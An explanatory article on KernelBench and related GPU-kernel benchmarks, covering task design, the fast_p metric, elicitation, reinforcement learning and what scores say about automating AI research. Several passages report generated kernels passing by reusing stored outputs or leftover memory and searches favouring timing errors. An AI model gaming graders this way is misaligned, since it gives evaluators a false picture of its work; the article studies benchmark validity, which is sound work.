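# What KernelBench and similar benchmarks show about autonomous AI research and development

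## Why are GPU kernels used to test whether AI can do AI research?

KernelBench is a benchmark of 250 programming tasks that measures how well language models write fast code for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing behind modern AI. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) introduced it to find out whether a model could take over this slow and specialised engineering work. People have since used its scores, and those of similar coding benchmarks, as evidence in a much broader argument about whether AI systems can carry out AI research and development (R&D) themselves and so speed up their own improvement.

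### What a kernel does

A GPU contains many processors that work in parallel. A kernel is a function that runs on the GPU, and starting one is called a launch. A single launch starts many threads, often millions, each running the kernel's code on its own piece of the data, as NVIDIA's *Programming Model* explains. The data is stored in the GPU's main memory, called global memory. Each processor also has its own small on-chip memory, which is much faster to access but far too small to hold a whole model.

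Most AI researchers rarely write kernels. They write in PyTorch, a Python library in which one line of code specifies an operation on a large array of numbers, and PyTorch runs a ready-made kernel for it. In its default "eager" mode, PyTorch runs these operations one at a time, which is convenient but often inefficient.

A single layer of a neural network shows the waste. The layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of learned weights and then applies an activation function, a simple rule for each number in the result. A common one is ReLU, which, in the definition that NVIDIA's *Fusing Epilog Operations with Matrix Multiplication Using nvmath-python* gives, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones alone. With one kernel per operation, the GPU does this:

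1. It reads the weights and inputs from global memory, multiplies them, and writes the product back to global memory.
2. It reads the product again, sets the negative numbers to zero, and writes the result back.

When one kernel multiplies two matrices and another sets the negative numbers in the product to zero, the product crosses between the processors and global memory three times. A fused kernel sets each negative number to zero while it is still on the chip and writes out only the finished result, so the product crosses once. Colfax Research's *Epilogue Fusion in CUTLASS with Epilogue Visitor Trees* lists two savings from fusion, the extra trip through memory and the overhead of launching a second kernel. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the product is 65,536 by 8,192 numbers at two bytes each, or a little over a gigabyte, so fusion avoids moving a little over two gigabytes.

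This matters because GPUs calculate much faster than they fetch data from global memory. In *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles*, Horace He (2022) writes that NVIDIA's A100 chip can perform about 20 trillion ordinary calculations in the time it takes to load about 400 billion numbers. By his estimate, an operation has to do around a hundred calculations on each number before the arithmetic takes longer than moving the data to and from memory, and ReLU does only about one.

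NVIDIA has timed an even simpler pair of operations, taking the absolute value of every number in an array and then adding them up. Two separate kernels moved 3 GB and took 3.51 milliseconds, while one fused kernel moved 1 GB and took 1.18 milliseconds. Both versions moved data at almost the same rate, so the fused kernel was about three times faster because it moved less data. Fusing a ReLU into a very large matrix multiplication gives a proportionally smaller gain, because the multiplication alone takes so long.

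PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, can find some of these savings by fusing simple sequences of operations automatically, though NVIDIA warns that a small change to the code can make it drop a fusion without notice. More ambitious fusions have mostly needed people. *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B* (2025) describes how Hazy Research, a Stanford group, fused an entire small language model into one kernel and ran it more than 1.5 times as fast as existing systems. According to *MPK* (2025), building such kernels by hand takes a lot of engineering and deep knowledge of GPUs. The paper proposes a compiler to do this work instead.

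### What speed buys

A company pays for GPUs by the hour or buys a fixed number of them, so a program that finishes sooner costs less to run. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, roughly estimated in early 2025 that optimised kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide. A company can also use the saved computing time to train a larger model on the chips it already has. Automating kernel optimisation could also save scarce engineering labour. In *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, METR guesses that a leading AI company puts about five engineer-years into making each new model architecture run efficiently.

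Kernels also affect which research ideas survive. *KernelBench*, a post from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, the group behind the benchmark, describes a hypothetical researcher with a new attention mechanism (attention is the part of a language model that relates words to one another) that could make models 30% more efficient. The PyTorch prototype runs five times slower than ordinary attention, which has had years of kernel work while the new version has had none. The researcher must then spend weeks writing kernels before anyone can compare the two fairly. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, went through a similar delay. Ouyang and colleagues point out that its best-known fast attention kernel, FlashAttention, appeared five years after the design, and that moving the algorithm to NVIDIA's next generation of chips took two more years.

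### Where kernel writing falls in AI research

There is no single agreed list of the stages of AI R&D. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, use four: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which for them includes writing the code), running them, and analysing the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the work that its researchers hand to AI agents into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. It took that scheme from the research group Epoch AI, which had found the standard database of occupations too vague to track research automation. The researcher with the new attention mechanism would go through something like this:

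1. Choosing a question: is a cheaper form of attention worth looking for?
2. Designing an experiment: which models to train, how large, and what to compare them with.
3. Writing the code: the model, the data handling, and kernels fast enough to make the run affordable.
4. Running it: spreading the work over many machines and watching for failures.
5. Interpreting the results: is the gain real, or did one lucky setting produce it?
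6. Deciding what to do next: scale the idea up, repair it or drop it.

Writing kernels is one part of writing the code for AI research. A KernelBench task begins after someone has decided exactly what the computer should calculate, and it ends before anyone trains a model. The model being tested works towards a fixed goal, though it makes small decisions such as which optimisation to try after one fails.

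Choosing the next step in open-ended research is a different task, which the AI company Anthropic has tested separately. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that used difficult decision points from real research sessions. Anthropic's model Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

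### Why benchmark builders like kernels

GPU kernels are easy to grade automatically. The grader runs the original PyTorch program and the model's replacement on the same random inputs, compares the outputs, and times both. Ouyang and colleagues call this "automatically verifiable". Nobody has to write a sample solution beforehand or read the submitted code afterwards, and scores can keep improving until kernels reach the limits of the hardware. According to METR, the original evaluation cost less than a dollar per problem. By contrast, judging whether someone chose a good research question takes an expert, and perhaps a year's wait to see the results.

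Unlike the answers to most tests, the kernels that an AI writes can also be useful in themselves. Ouyang and colleagues drew most of their tasks from the kinds of operation that working AI models use, and they state that progress on KernelBench "directly translates to faster practical kernels".

But when a program can grade a task, developers can also train models on it with reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that score well. Epoch AI analyzed whether AI progress had sped up and found acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to check. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. Kernel writing is easy to check, so kernel scores could improve much more than models' ability to choose research questions or interpret results.

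### Automation and acceleration

Researchers measure whether AI can do AI research because it could create a feedback loop, with AI systems building better AI systems that make further improvements. In some economic models, this loop would compress many years of progress into months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. Chan and colleagues also worry about oversight, since a company that needs fewer human researchers has fewer people who understand what it is building.

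The companies treat the prospect as near. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules at the time of the announcement. Several companies' safety policies also tie precautions to how much AI research their models can do.

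Research automation is AI systems doing R&D work that people would otherwise do, and research acceleration is how much faster AI progress goes as a result. A company can automate much of its research without accelerating it much. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and the other half cannot go any faster, even instantaneous coding at most doubles the output. Thomas Kwa of METR has applied this kind of limit to Anthropic's figures on its own coding. OpenAI says its researchers write more code and run more experiments, but it expects overall progress to lag behind those increases because of other bottlenecks, including computing power.

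METR (2026), reviewing a risk report by Anthropic, objected that the company's argument did not account for the possibility that AI R&D could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated. People could still be choosing every research question while AI makes the work between their decisions several times faster.

### From a score to a claim about research

Psychologists have long faced a version of this measurement problem. They cannot observe a trait such as intelligence or extraversion directly, so they write a test and then have to argue that it captures the trait. This is called construct validity. For AI benchmarks, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines it as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about what the benchmark targets. The paper reviews 445 language-model benchmarks and finds that only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence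 of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Bean and colleagues break a benchmark into the phenomenon it is meant to measure, a task that stands in for that phenomenon, and a metric that scores the task. KernelBench's task and metric are the same for everyone who cites it, but the phenomenon varies. Some readers take the score as a measure of kernel writing, and others take it as a measure of AI's ability to do AI research. The same score can be decent evidence for one claim and poor evidence for the other, so KernelBench's validity has to be judged separately for each.

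*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that using many benchmarks should partly cancel out the flaws of individual ones, provided researchers analyse the results with proper measurement models. That seems right for flaws that differ between benchmarks, but adding benchmarks does not help with a flaw they share, such as narrow coverage. Chan and colleagues observe that current evaluations of AI R&D mostly cover software engineering.

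Concluding from a KernelBench score that an AI can do research autonomously takes four inferences, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. From the score to a real speedup. The new kernel has to do the same work as the original and do it faster, outside the test as well as in it. METR removed 45 of the 250 tasks before using the benchmark, some of them because a program could pass by storing an earlier output and returning it again. It also threw out one suspiciously fast solution that had probably picked up the correct answer from leftover memory. The evidence needed here is stricter checking and timing.

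2. From real speedups to skill at kernel engineering. METR's agents made the code about 1.8 times faster on average with the best single model of early 2025, yet they could not adapt FlashAttention 2, an expert-written kernel, to new constraints. Those models are old now and their failures are no guide to current ones. The gap in the test is still there, though: KernelBench tasks start from plain PyTorch code that nobody has tuned, run on a single GPU, and come with no human results for comparison. Evidence of skill would come from harder starting points and from experts attempting the same tasks.

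3. From kernel-engineering skill to faster AI development. A kernel is one component of a model, and running the model is one component of research. *FlashFuser* (2025), which presents a compiler for fusing kernels, reports kernels up to 3.3 times faster than highly tuned libraries and a gain of 1.24 times for the whole computation. At that rate a job that took 100 hours takes about 81. How much sooner a research project then finishes depends on how much of it people spent waiting for the GPU, and only measurements of whole projects can settle that.

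4. From faster AI development to autonomous research. FlashFuser and torch.compile both produce faster kernels with no human writing them, and nobody takes a compiler for a researcher. A language model that only wrote superb kernels would be in the same position, useful to people who had already decided what to build. Evidence of autonomy has to come from work in which the system picks the question and decides when to give up on it. Chan and colleagues list generating and selecting ideas among the abilities for which evaluators still need to build more tests.

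## How does KernelBench turn a program into a score?

A KernelBench task is a short Python file that contains a piece of a neural network written in ordinary PyTorch. Ouyang and colleagues print one task in full, which multiplies two matrices.

### One task, step by step

The file defines a class named Model. Its main function does the calculation, here in a single line that multiplies matrix A by matrix B. Two short helper functions supply the random test data and any settings the network needs. A has 256 rows and 131,072 columns, and B has 131,072 rows and 256 columns. Their product is a 256 by 256 matrix, and each of its 65,536 entries is a sum of 131,072 terms. Every test uses these same sizes and changes only the numbers in the matrices.

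The language model being tested receives this file in a prompt that opens with an instruction to write custom kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs. The model may choose which operations to replace, which to fuse, and whether to use a different algorithm. The prompt also contains one worked example, which adds two rows of 128 numbers, first in PyTorch and then with a CUDA kernel. It ends with a request for complete code and nothing else. In the original one-attempt test, the model could not run its code or see an error message before submitting it.

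The model's answer is a class named ModelNew, with the CUDA code embedded in the Python file. In the sample answer for this task, each GPU thread calculates one entry of the product matrix by looping through its 131,072 terms. This gives the right result, but the threads repeatedly fetch the same rows and columns from global memory. A faster kernel would use tiling, loading a block of each matrix into on-chip memory once so that many threads can share it.

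The grader then does the following:

1. It compiles the CUDA code. If the code does not compile, the attempt fails.
2. It runs Model and ModelNew on five sets of random inputs and compares their outputs. All five must match within a tolerance of 0.01 plus 1% of the correct value, so where the correct number is 300, the kernel's may be off by about 3.
3. It runs each version three times to warm up the GPU, then times 100 runs of each and takes the averages.
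4. It divides Model's average time by ModelNew's. If Model takes 2 milliseconds and ModelNew takes 1, the speedup is 2.

The grader needs some tolerance because computers round their results, and adding 131,072 terms in a different order gives a slightly different sum. Ouyang and colleagues chose a threshold they call "generous" to allow for kernels that use less precise numbers or a different algorithm.

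Ouyang and colleagues test each kernel on five sample inputs because no method can decide for every pair of programs whether they always give the same output. To check whether five tests were enough, they compared the results of 5 tests with those of 100 on a batch of 100 generated kernels. Fifty kernels passed every test, 19 gave wrong values every time, and the other 31 failed to compile, crashed or returned an output of the wrong shape. No kernel passed some tests and failed others, so more tests of the same kind would not have caught any more faulty kernels in that batch. The experiment doesn't show whether kernels break on inputs of other sizes, because every task has fixed sizes.

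### The levels

Ouyang and colleagues sort the tasks by how much of a neural network each one contains:

- Level 1 has 100 tasks with one operation each, such as a matrix multiplication, a ReLU or a convolution (the basic operation of many image-recognition networks).
- Level 2 has 100 tasks, each a sequence of several operations that a single kernel could fuse.
- Level 3 has 50 whole architectures, among them the image classifier AlexNet and the small language model MiniGPT.
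- Level 4 has 20 "aspirational" tasks. These are language models from Hugging Face, a company that hosts a widely used open-source library, and a solver would have to read the library's source code and change it.

Ouyang and colleagues published no results for Level 4, and METR left it out too, so a "KernelBench score" normally means a score on the other 250 tasks.

Many of the tasks are partly synthetic. For Level 2, a script picked one main operation at random, such as a convolution, and two to five smaller operations to follow it. A language model then wrote the PyTorch code, and the researchers cleaned it up and checked it. The operations are real, but people may never have used them in that order. Level 3 is closer to working software, though METR notes that most of its architectures date from the mid-2010s. METR wrote 14 extra tasks, called Level 5, based on newer systems, including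 the language model DeepSeek-V3. *KernelBench v0.1*, a later release from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, has repaired and resized tasks, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the version.

Higher levels are not always harder. At Level 1, PyTorch passes the single operation to a kernel that experts have already tuned, which leaves little to gain. Level 2 leaves more room because PyTorch's eager mode does not fuse the operations. Level 3 programs are long and easy to break, but a model can leave most of the code unchanged. OpenAI's o1 made one Level 3 task 1.9 times faster by fusing three small steps of an attention calculation while leaving the large matrix multiplications to PyTorch.

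### From speedups to fast_p

Each task now has a verdict of correct or incorrect and, if correct, a speedup. Ouyang and colleagues wanted one number that would penalise both a model that writes a few very fast kernels and fails everywhere else, and a model that writes many correct but slow ones. Their metric is fast_p, the share of all tasks whose kernel is correct and has a speedup greater than p:

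$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{correct}_i \text{ and } \text{speedup}_i > p\right]$$

N is the number of tasks, including failed ones, and the bracket equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Setting p to 0 gives the share of kernels that are correct at any speed. Setting it to 1 gives fast_1, the figure people usually quote, which is the share that are correct and faster than the reference. Ouyang and colleagues intended users to raise p as models improved.

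At any single threshold, fast_p records only whether a kernel is fast enough, regardless of the margin. Ouyang and colleagues describe a convolution task on which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made ten successive attempts. Its first kernel took 9.1 milliseconds and its best took 1.13, an eightfold improvement. PyTorch took 0.47 milliseconds, so the best kernel's speedup was about 0.42, which adds nothing to fast_1. On another task, a model wrote a kernel that skipped multiplications by the zeros in a diagonal matrix and ran 13 times as fast as PyTorch. For fast_1, that counts the same as a kernel that is 3% faster. Very small gains may also be timing noise, and METR required a gain of more than 2% when it counted the problems its agents had sped up.

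### What models scored in February 2025

With one attempt per task, DeepSeek-R1 did best, with kernels that beat PyTorch on 49 of the 250 tasks (19.6%). OpenAI's o1 beat it on 40 and GPT-4o on 9. The paper's often-quoted summary is that the best models matched PyTorch in "less than 20%" of cases. That figure is an average over levels with very different results, and it counts only kernels that beat PyTorch, not those that just matched it.

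Ouyang and colleagues also let DeepSeek-R1 revise its code over ten attempts per task. After each attempt, the model received its previous code, any compiler errors or test results, and a breakdown of the running time. A task counted as a success if any attempt was correct and faster than PyTorch.

| DeepSeek-R1 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, one attempt | 67% | 62% | 8% |
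| Correct and faster (fast_1), one attempt | 12% | 36% | 2% |
| Correct, ten rounds | 95% | 92% | 42% |
| Correct and faster (fast_1), ten rounds | 43% | 72% | 18% |

(The paper's introduction gives 12% as the one-attempt score for Level 3. Its results tables give 2%.)

Over half of R1's first attempts were correct, but most of the correct ones were slower than PyTorch, so speed was a separate difficulty from correctness. Feedback doubled R1's Level 2 score from 36% to 72%. Seeing only its own earlier code raised the score to 44%. Adding compiler errors and test results raised it to 62%, and adding the timing breakdown raised it to 72%. Later work got much larger gains from more elaborate scaffolds.

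The score also depends on the GPU. Ouyang and colleagues ran their tests on an NVIDIA L40S, where R1's one-attempt Level 2 kernels had a fast_1 of 36%. When they timed the same kernels on an A10G, fast_1 was 47%.

These results have since been surpassed. *EGG* (2026) describes a system in which copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 write, profile and debug kernels in fixed stages. It produced a correct kernel for every task and reached a fast_1 of 72% on Level 1, 100% on Level 2 and 94% on Level 3. Since 100% is the maximum, fast_1 on Level 2 can't distinguish this system from a better one. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, scored 72%, 84% and 92% in the same comparison, so a high fast_1 against eager PyTorch is easier to achieve than it seems.

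### One set of results, three summaries

Researchers also report average speedups, and the choice of average can change the conclusion. Suppose a model writes kernels for six tasks. Five are correct, with speedups of 0.5, 0.8, 1, 2 and 4, and one gives a wrong answer.

| Task | Speedup | Faster than the reference? | In the mean over correct kernels | In the mean with the reference as fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
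| A | 0.5 | no | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | no | 0.8 | 1 |
| C | 1 | no | 1 | 1 |
| D | 2 | yes | 2 | 2 |
| E | 4 | yes | 4 | 4 |
| F | wrong answer | no | left out | 1 |
| **Summary** | | **2/6 (33%)** | **1.26** | **1.41** |

Both averages are geometric means, calculated by multiplying n values together and taking the nth root. For the five correct kernels, the product is 3.2 and its fifth root is 1.26. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) explains the choice with two kernels, one half as fast as the reference and one twice as fast. The ordinary average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, which looks like a gain, but the geometric mean is 1 because halving and doubling cancel out.

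fast_1 answers the question "how often does the model beat the reference?" It gives no idea of by how much. On Level 1 in the *EGG* comparison, the GPT-5.1 system and torch.compile both scored 72%, yet the system's average speedup was 1.83 and the compiler's was 1.09.

The mean over correct kernels measures how fast the code is when it works. It can reward failure, since a model that solved only task E would score 4. It can also fall when a model improves. If the model in the example replaced its failed attempt at task F with a correct kernel that ran at half the reference's speed, its mean would drop from 1.26 to 1.08. Zang and colleagues report a real case of the same problem. The coding agent Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, solved 87% of their 210 tasks with a mean speedup of 0.78, while a much weaker model, Qwen3.5-27b, solved 11% with a mean of 1.01. Zang and colleagues warn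 readers not to rank systems by this number, because each system's mean covers a different set of tasks. A fair comparison would use only the tasks that both solved.

METR's summary replaces every failure and slowdown with the reference code, which turns the six results into 1, 1, 1, 2, 4 and 1, with a geometric mean of 1.41. This score measures how much someone would gain by using the model's kernel only when it helps, which is a sensible measure for an engineer who can test each kernel before adopting it. The score can never fall below 1, however bad the model is, and it doesn't distinguish a correct kernel that only matches the reference's speed from one that gives a wrong answer. When METR applied this method to the kernels from the original KernelBench experiments, taking the best model's kernel for each task, the score was only 1.05.

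Some researchers give a wrong answer a speedup of zero and take an ordinary average, which for the six tasks is 1.38. *HPC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific and other high-performance code, reports a measure of this kind alongside the model's success rate. Plotting fast_p for every value of p gives a falling curve, and *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) points out that the area between two systems' curves equals the difference between their average speedups, with failures counted as zero. The whole curve therefore shows both how often gains occur and how large they are, and fast_1 is one point on it.

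None of these figures measures the total computing time saved, because they all count every task equally. In KernelBench, a rarely used loss function counts as much as a matrix multiplication that might take up most of a model's running time. Suppose tasks A to F originally took one hour each and the engineer kept only the faster kernels. The total would fall from 6 hours to 4.75, a speedup of 1.26 (it matches the figure in the table by coincidence). If task E had originally taken five hours instead of one, the same kernels would cut the total from 10 hours to 5.75, a speedup of 1.74. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that addresses this by drawing its tasks from records of running systems and weighting each kernel by its share of the running time.

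### What the tasks leave out

Every KernelBench task runs on a single GPU, so none tests communication between GPUs. Large AI models run on many GPUs at once, and engineers write kernels that send some results while calculating others. *CommBench* (2026) contains over 100 communication tasks, from passing data between two GPUs to fusing a data exchange with a matrix multiplication.

The tasks also cover only the forward pass, in which a network turns an input into an output. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight and uses its own kernels. Ouyang and colleagues call the forward pass a first step. Numerical errors small enough to fall within KernelBench's tolerance can still disrupt training. METR notes that in practice engineers may also check that a model still trains stably and performs as well with the new kernel.

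Ouyang and colleagues deliberately fixed the input sizes because they wanted models to produce specialised kernels with little effort, and a kernel for one known size can be faster than a general one. Some real programs run at one size, but many do not, and a kernel that works only for matrices with 256 rows can earn full marks. Zang and colleagues instead test each operation on a range of cases. For softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to 1, a kernel must pass 18 combinations of size, number format and direction. Some other tests use deliberately awkward sizes, such as 40,999.

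Ouyang and colleagues supplied no expert solutions for comparison, partly because they expected people to run the tasks on many kinds of hardware. A speedup of 1.5 therefore does not show whether a good engineer would have stopped there or reached 5. *D2K-Bench* (2026) reports expert implementations alongside the models' kernels on its 26 tasks. *EGG* includes a comparison outside KernelBench with three handwritten kernels published on GitHub. The AI system's versions were 1.08 to 1.63 times as fast, but the sample is small, and AI companies may have better kernels that they do not publish.

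METR considers the plain PyTorch starting code much easier to improve on than a tuned kernel, and more like what a small research group would have than what a company running a model at large scale would. Zang and colleagues tested models against expert work by including 50 routines from cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix calculations. Claude Code with Opus 4.6, which is no longer Anthropic's strongest model, wrote correct replacements for 94% of them, but these ran at about half the library's speed on average. *FastKernels* (2026) swaps the generated kernels into complete models handling real requests and compares each set with the code already in production.

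## How much does the score depend on how the model is run?

DeepSeek-R1's score on KernelBench's Level 2 doubled when the model could test and revise its code, with no change to the model itself. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the work of getting a model's best performance. It includes writing better prompts, building a better scaffold (the software that lets a model run its code, see the results and try again), allowing more attempts, and fine-tuning. In February 2025, METR showed how much elicitation could improve a model's performance.

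### METR's KernelAgent

METR wrote a scaffold called KernelAgent and ran it with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, the three models whose original KernelBench kernels it used for comparison. On each task it worked like this:

1. Eight attempts start in parallel. Each has the reference program and documentation for CUDA and for Triton, a Python-like language for writing kernels. The model may use either language or improve the PyTorch code directly.
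2. KernelAgent tests and times each finished attempt.
3. It picks an earlier attempt or the reference program, based on speed, and starts a new attempt from there.
4. This continues for 300 attempts, or 40 with o1, which cost eight times as much. The fastest correct kernel is the result.

METR left out the flawed KernelBench tasks and added its own Level 5, which includes Llama, image and video generators, and state space models (an alternative to the Transformer). Solutions at this level averaged 500 lines.

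The three models' original kernels averaged a speedup of only 1.05 by METR's measure, which uses the reference code wherever no kernel is faster. With KernelAgent, the same three models reached 1.81 on an H100 GPU. OpenAI's newer o3-mini reached 1.81 alone, and taking the best kernel from any of the models gave an average of 2.01. METR attributes most of the improvement to the scaffold and better prompts, but it also allowed far more attempts and a wider choice of languages, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects.

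KernelAgent cost up to $35 per task, compared with less than a dollar in the original tests, and the whole project took about four engineer-weeks. The speedup was still rising after 200 to 300 attempts, so METR's score was also below the models' limit.

With o3-mini, optimising a program paid for itself after an average of 27 hours of computing on an H100. At a speedup of 1.81, a 27-hour job finishes in about 15 hours, so the optimisation saves money if it costs less than 12 hours of GPU rental. This is a rough estimate because the speedup varied between tasks. Human kernel engineers often cost thousands of dollars per kernel, which only a much larger job can repay. METR therefore saw a use for these agents in small projects with computing budgets of only hundreds of dollars.

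METR said its agents could not automate the work of expert kernel engineers. KernelBench's starting code is easy to improve, and the agents' kernels were never as original or sophisticated as the best published ones, such as FlashAttention 2. METR thought this was partly because of limits on how much the models could write at once and how well the agent managed long contexts, but it doubted that a similar agent would ever write such kernels. It also estimated that leading companies spend about 100,000 times more on optimising each new architecture than its agents did. Those companies keep their kernels private, so outsiders can't compare the results. The difference in spending is a reason to be careful about either overrating or underrating the models, because a bigger budget might have got much more out of them.

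### Why a low score is weak evidence of inability

If the grading is sound, a high score shows that a model can do the tasks, but a low score shows only that it didn't do them under the conditions the evaluator chose. METR's results showed that the original KernelBench scores understated what GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 could do.

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with other models. They tested four models on all 250 KernelBench tasks, first by asking directly for a kernel and then with an evolutionary search. The search prompts included up to four of the fastest kernels so far, with their scores. A kernel counted as faster if it beat the reference by more than 1% on an A100. With the search, the number of faster kernels rose from 14 to 158 for o1, from 18 to 162 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 5 to 88 for Llama 3.1 405B. Llama's correct kernels rose from 68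 to 247.

The score also depends on how an evaluator divides a fixed number of kernels between separate attempts and rounds within each attempt. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) had a model trained to write kernels produce 128 per task in three ways. With 128 separate attempts, the best kernels averaged 0.65 times the speed of eager PyTorch, counting failed tasks as zero. The average rose to 1.02 with 32 attempts of four rounds each, and to 1.10 with 16 attempts of eight rounds each.

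Even the ranking of models can depend on how much time they get. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 25 tasks in speeding up or compressing parts of AI systems, with 12 or 24 hours for each task on H100 GPUs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led overall after a quarter of the time, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had overtaken it by the halfway point. In 135 of the 150 runs, the best score improved during the second half.

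Many of those late gains may be small. Hu and colleagues found 51 runs that set a new best after going at least a quarter of the budget without progress, but the gain was larger than 1% in only 29 of them. Some gains were substantial, though. On one compression task, Qwen 3.8 Flash stayed at a score of 6.05 for almost seven hours and then rose to 8.58, an improvement an evaluator would have missed by stopping the run when the curve looked flat.

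Agents also end their own runs too early. Hu and colleagues' scaffold prompts the model to keep working whenever it tries to finish before time is up. Turing's *Introducing KernelQuest* (2026) describes a benchmark with a one-hour limit. On KernelQuest, GPT-5.6 Sol used only 15 minutes on average and passed 26% of its runs, while Claude Opus 5 used 50 minutes and passed 67%. Sol's shorter runs could explain some of that gap, but the published results aren't enough to determine how much.

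A low score would still be decent evidence that the model couldn't do a task if several teams with good scaffolds and large budgets had all failed at it, but one low-budget attempt per task doesn't provide decent evidence of that.

### When it is fair to count the best of many attempts

It is reasonable to score a model on the best of 300 kernels, though it would be absurd to grade a student on the best of 300 exam answers. An engineer can generate 300 kernels, have a program test and time them, and use only the fastest one that passes. The unused kernels cost money but do no harm.

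If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one success. But someone who can't tell good answers from bad ones and picks one at random still has only a 5% chance of getting a good one.

Baronio and colleagues' results show how much the ability to choose is worth. When they took the best of 16 attempts, their model had a correct kernel on 82% of tasks and the average speedup was 1.10. A typical single attempt had a correct kernel on 46% of tasks and an average speedup of 0.40. (Even this lower figure uses a checker, since it counts the best of eight rounds within each attempt.)

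The same distinction appears in KernelQuest's 100 tasks, each with a target speed that a human engineer has already reached. The baseline is the faster of eager PyTorch and torch.compile, on an L40S GPU. Given three one-hour runs per task, Opus 5 reached the target at least once on 88 tasks, but at least twice on only 68. The 88 is relevant to an engineer who can run the agent three times and check every result, while the 67% pass rate is more relevant to someone who will run it once.

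Taking the best of many attempts also needs a checker that reliably catches errors, because the search will favour any error that makes a kernel look fast. In one KernelQuest task, 11 of 12 runs had measured times that beat the target, but only the slowest of those 11 was valid. Even among valid kernels, the search selects only for what the test measures. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) tested kernels that a search had optimised for one input size. Kernels for two simple operations lost performance at other sizes, while those for a block from an image-recognition network kept their gains.

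Most research decisions have no such checker. A model can propose 300 research questions as easily as 300 kernels, but an expert then has to choose among them and may choose badly. The useful measure is then the quality of the proposal the expert picks, which could be close to the average. Some work falls between these two cases. METR notes that checking whether a model still trains stably with a new kernel makes it harder to try many candidates. If each check requires a training run, testing 300 kernels takes 300 training runs.

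### Training on kernel tasks

The same automatic grader can supply the rewards for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model so that it writes high-scoring kernels more often. Developers can then get good kernels with less searching. However, if the model is trained on the test tasks, a high score no longer shows that it could handle new tasks.

METR tried a simpler method, fine-tuning GPT-4o on 1,200 of the best solutions that its agents had found for Levels 1 to 3. On Level 5, whose tasks were not in the training data, the fine-tuned model nearly matched o3-mini. It did much worse on the level's DeepSeek tasks than on its other tasks, and METR warns that the sample is small.

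Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning and reported much larger numbers. Kernels from their system, CUDA-L1, had a mean speedup of 3.12 over the reference code on an A100, across all 250 KernelBench tasks. The median was 1.42, and the mean is higher because of a few very large speedups, the largest being 120. Li and colleagues also write that the system's skill extends to unseen kernels. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *CUDA Agent* that CUDA-L1 was trained and tested on the same tasks. The overlap doesn't matter to someone who only wants fast kernels for those 250 tasks, but it means the score isn't evidence for the claim about unseen kernels.

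Baronio and colleagues separated the two. They trained a model called Kevin, starting from the open model QwQ-32B, on 180 tasks from Levels 1 and 2. They tested it on the 20 tasks they had held back and 80 new ones. Each kernel's score during training was

$$S = \begin{cases} 0.3 + \text{speedup} & \text{if the kernel is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A correct kernel at half the reference's speed scores 0.8, and one at twice its speed scores 2.3. Kevin was trained over several rounds of revision. Each round's reward was its own kernel's score plus the scores of later kernels, with each later score multiplied by 0.4 per round of delay. Suppose the first kernel fails, the second scores 1.3 and the third scores 2.3. The first round's reward is then 0 + 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.16 × 2.3, or about 0.89. Because a failed draft that leads to a good kernel is still rewarded, the model learns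 to try ideas that don't work immediately.

On the 100 test tasks, with 16 attempts of eight rounds each, training raised the share of tasks for which Kevin wrote a correct kernel from 56% to 82%. Its average speedup over eager PyTorch rose from 0.53 to 1.10 on H200 GPUs, compared with 0.78 for OpenAI's o4-mini under the same conditions. The gains transferred to unseen tasks, so Kevin learned more than the answers to its 180 training tasks. But Baronio and colleagues built the test tasks by the same method as the training tasks, with the same fixed input sizes, so the results don't show how far the skill extends.

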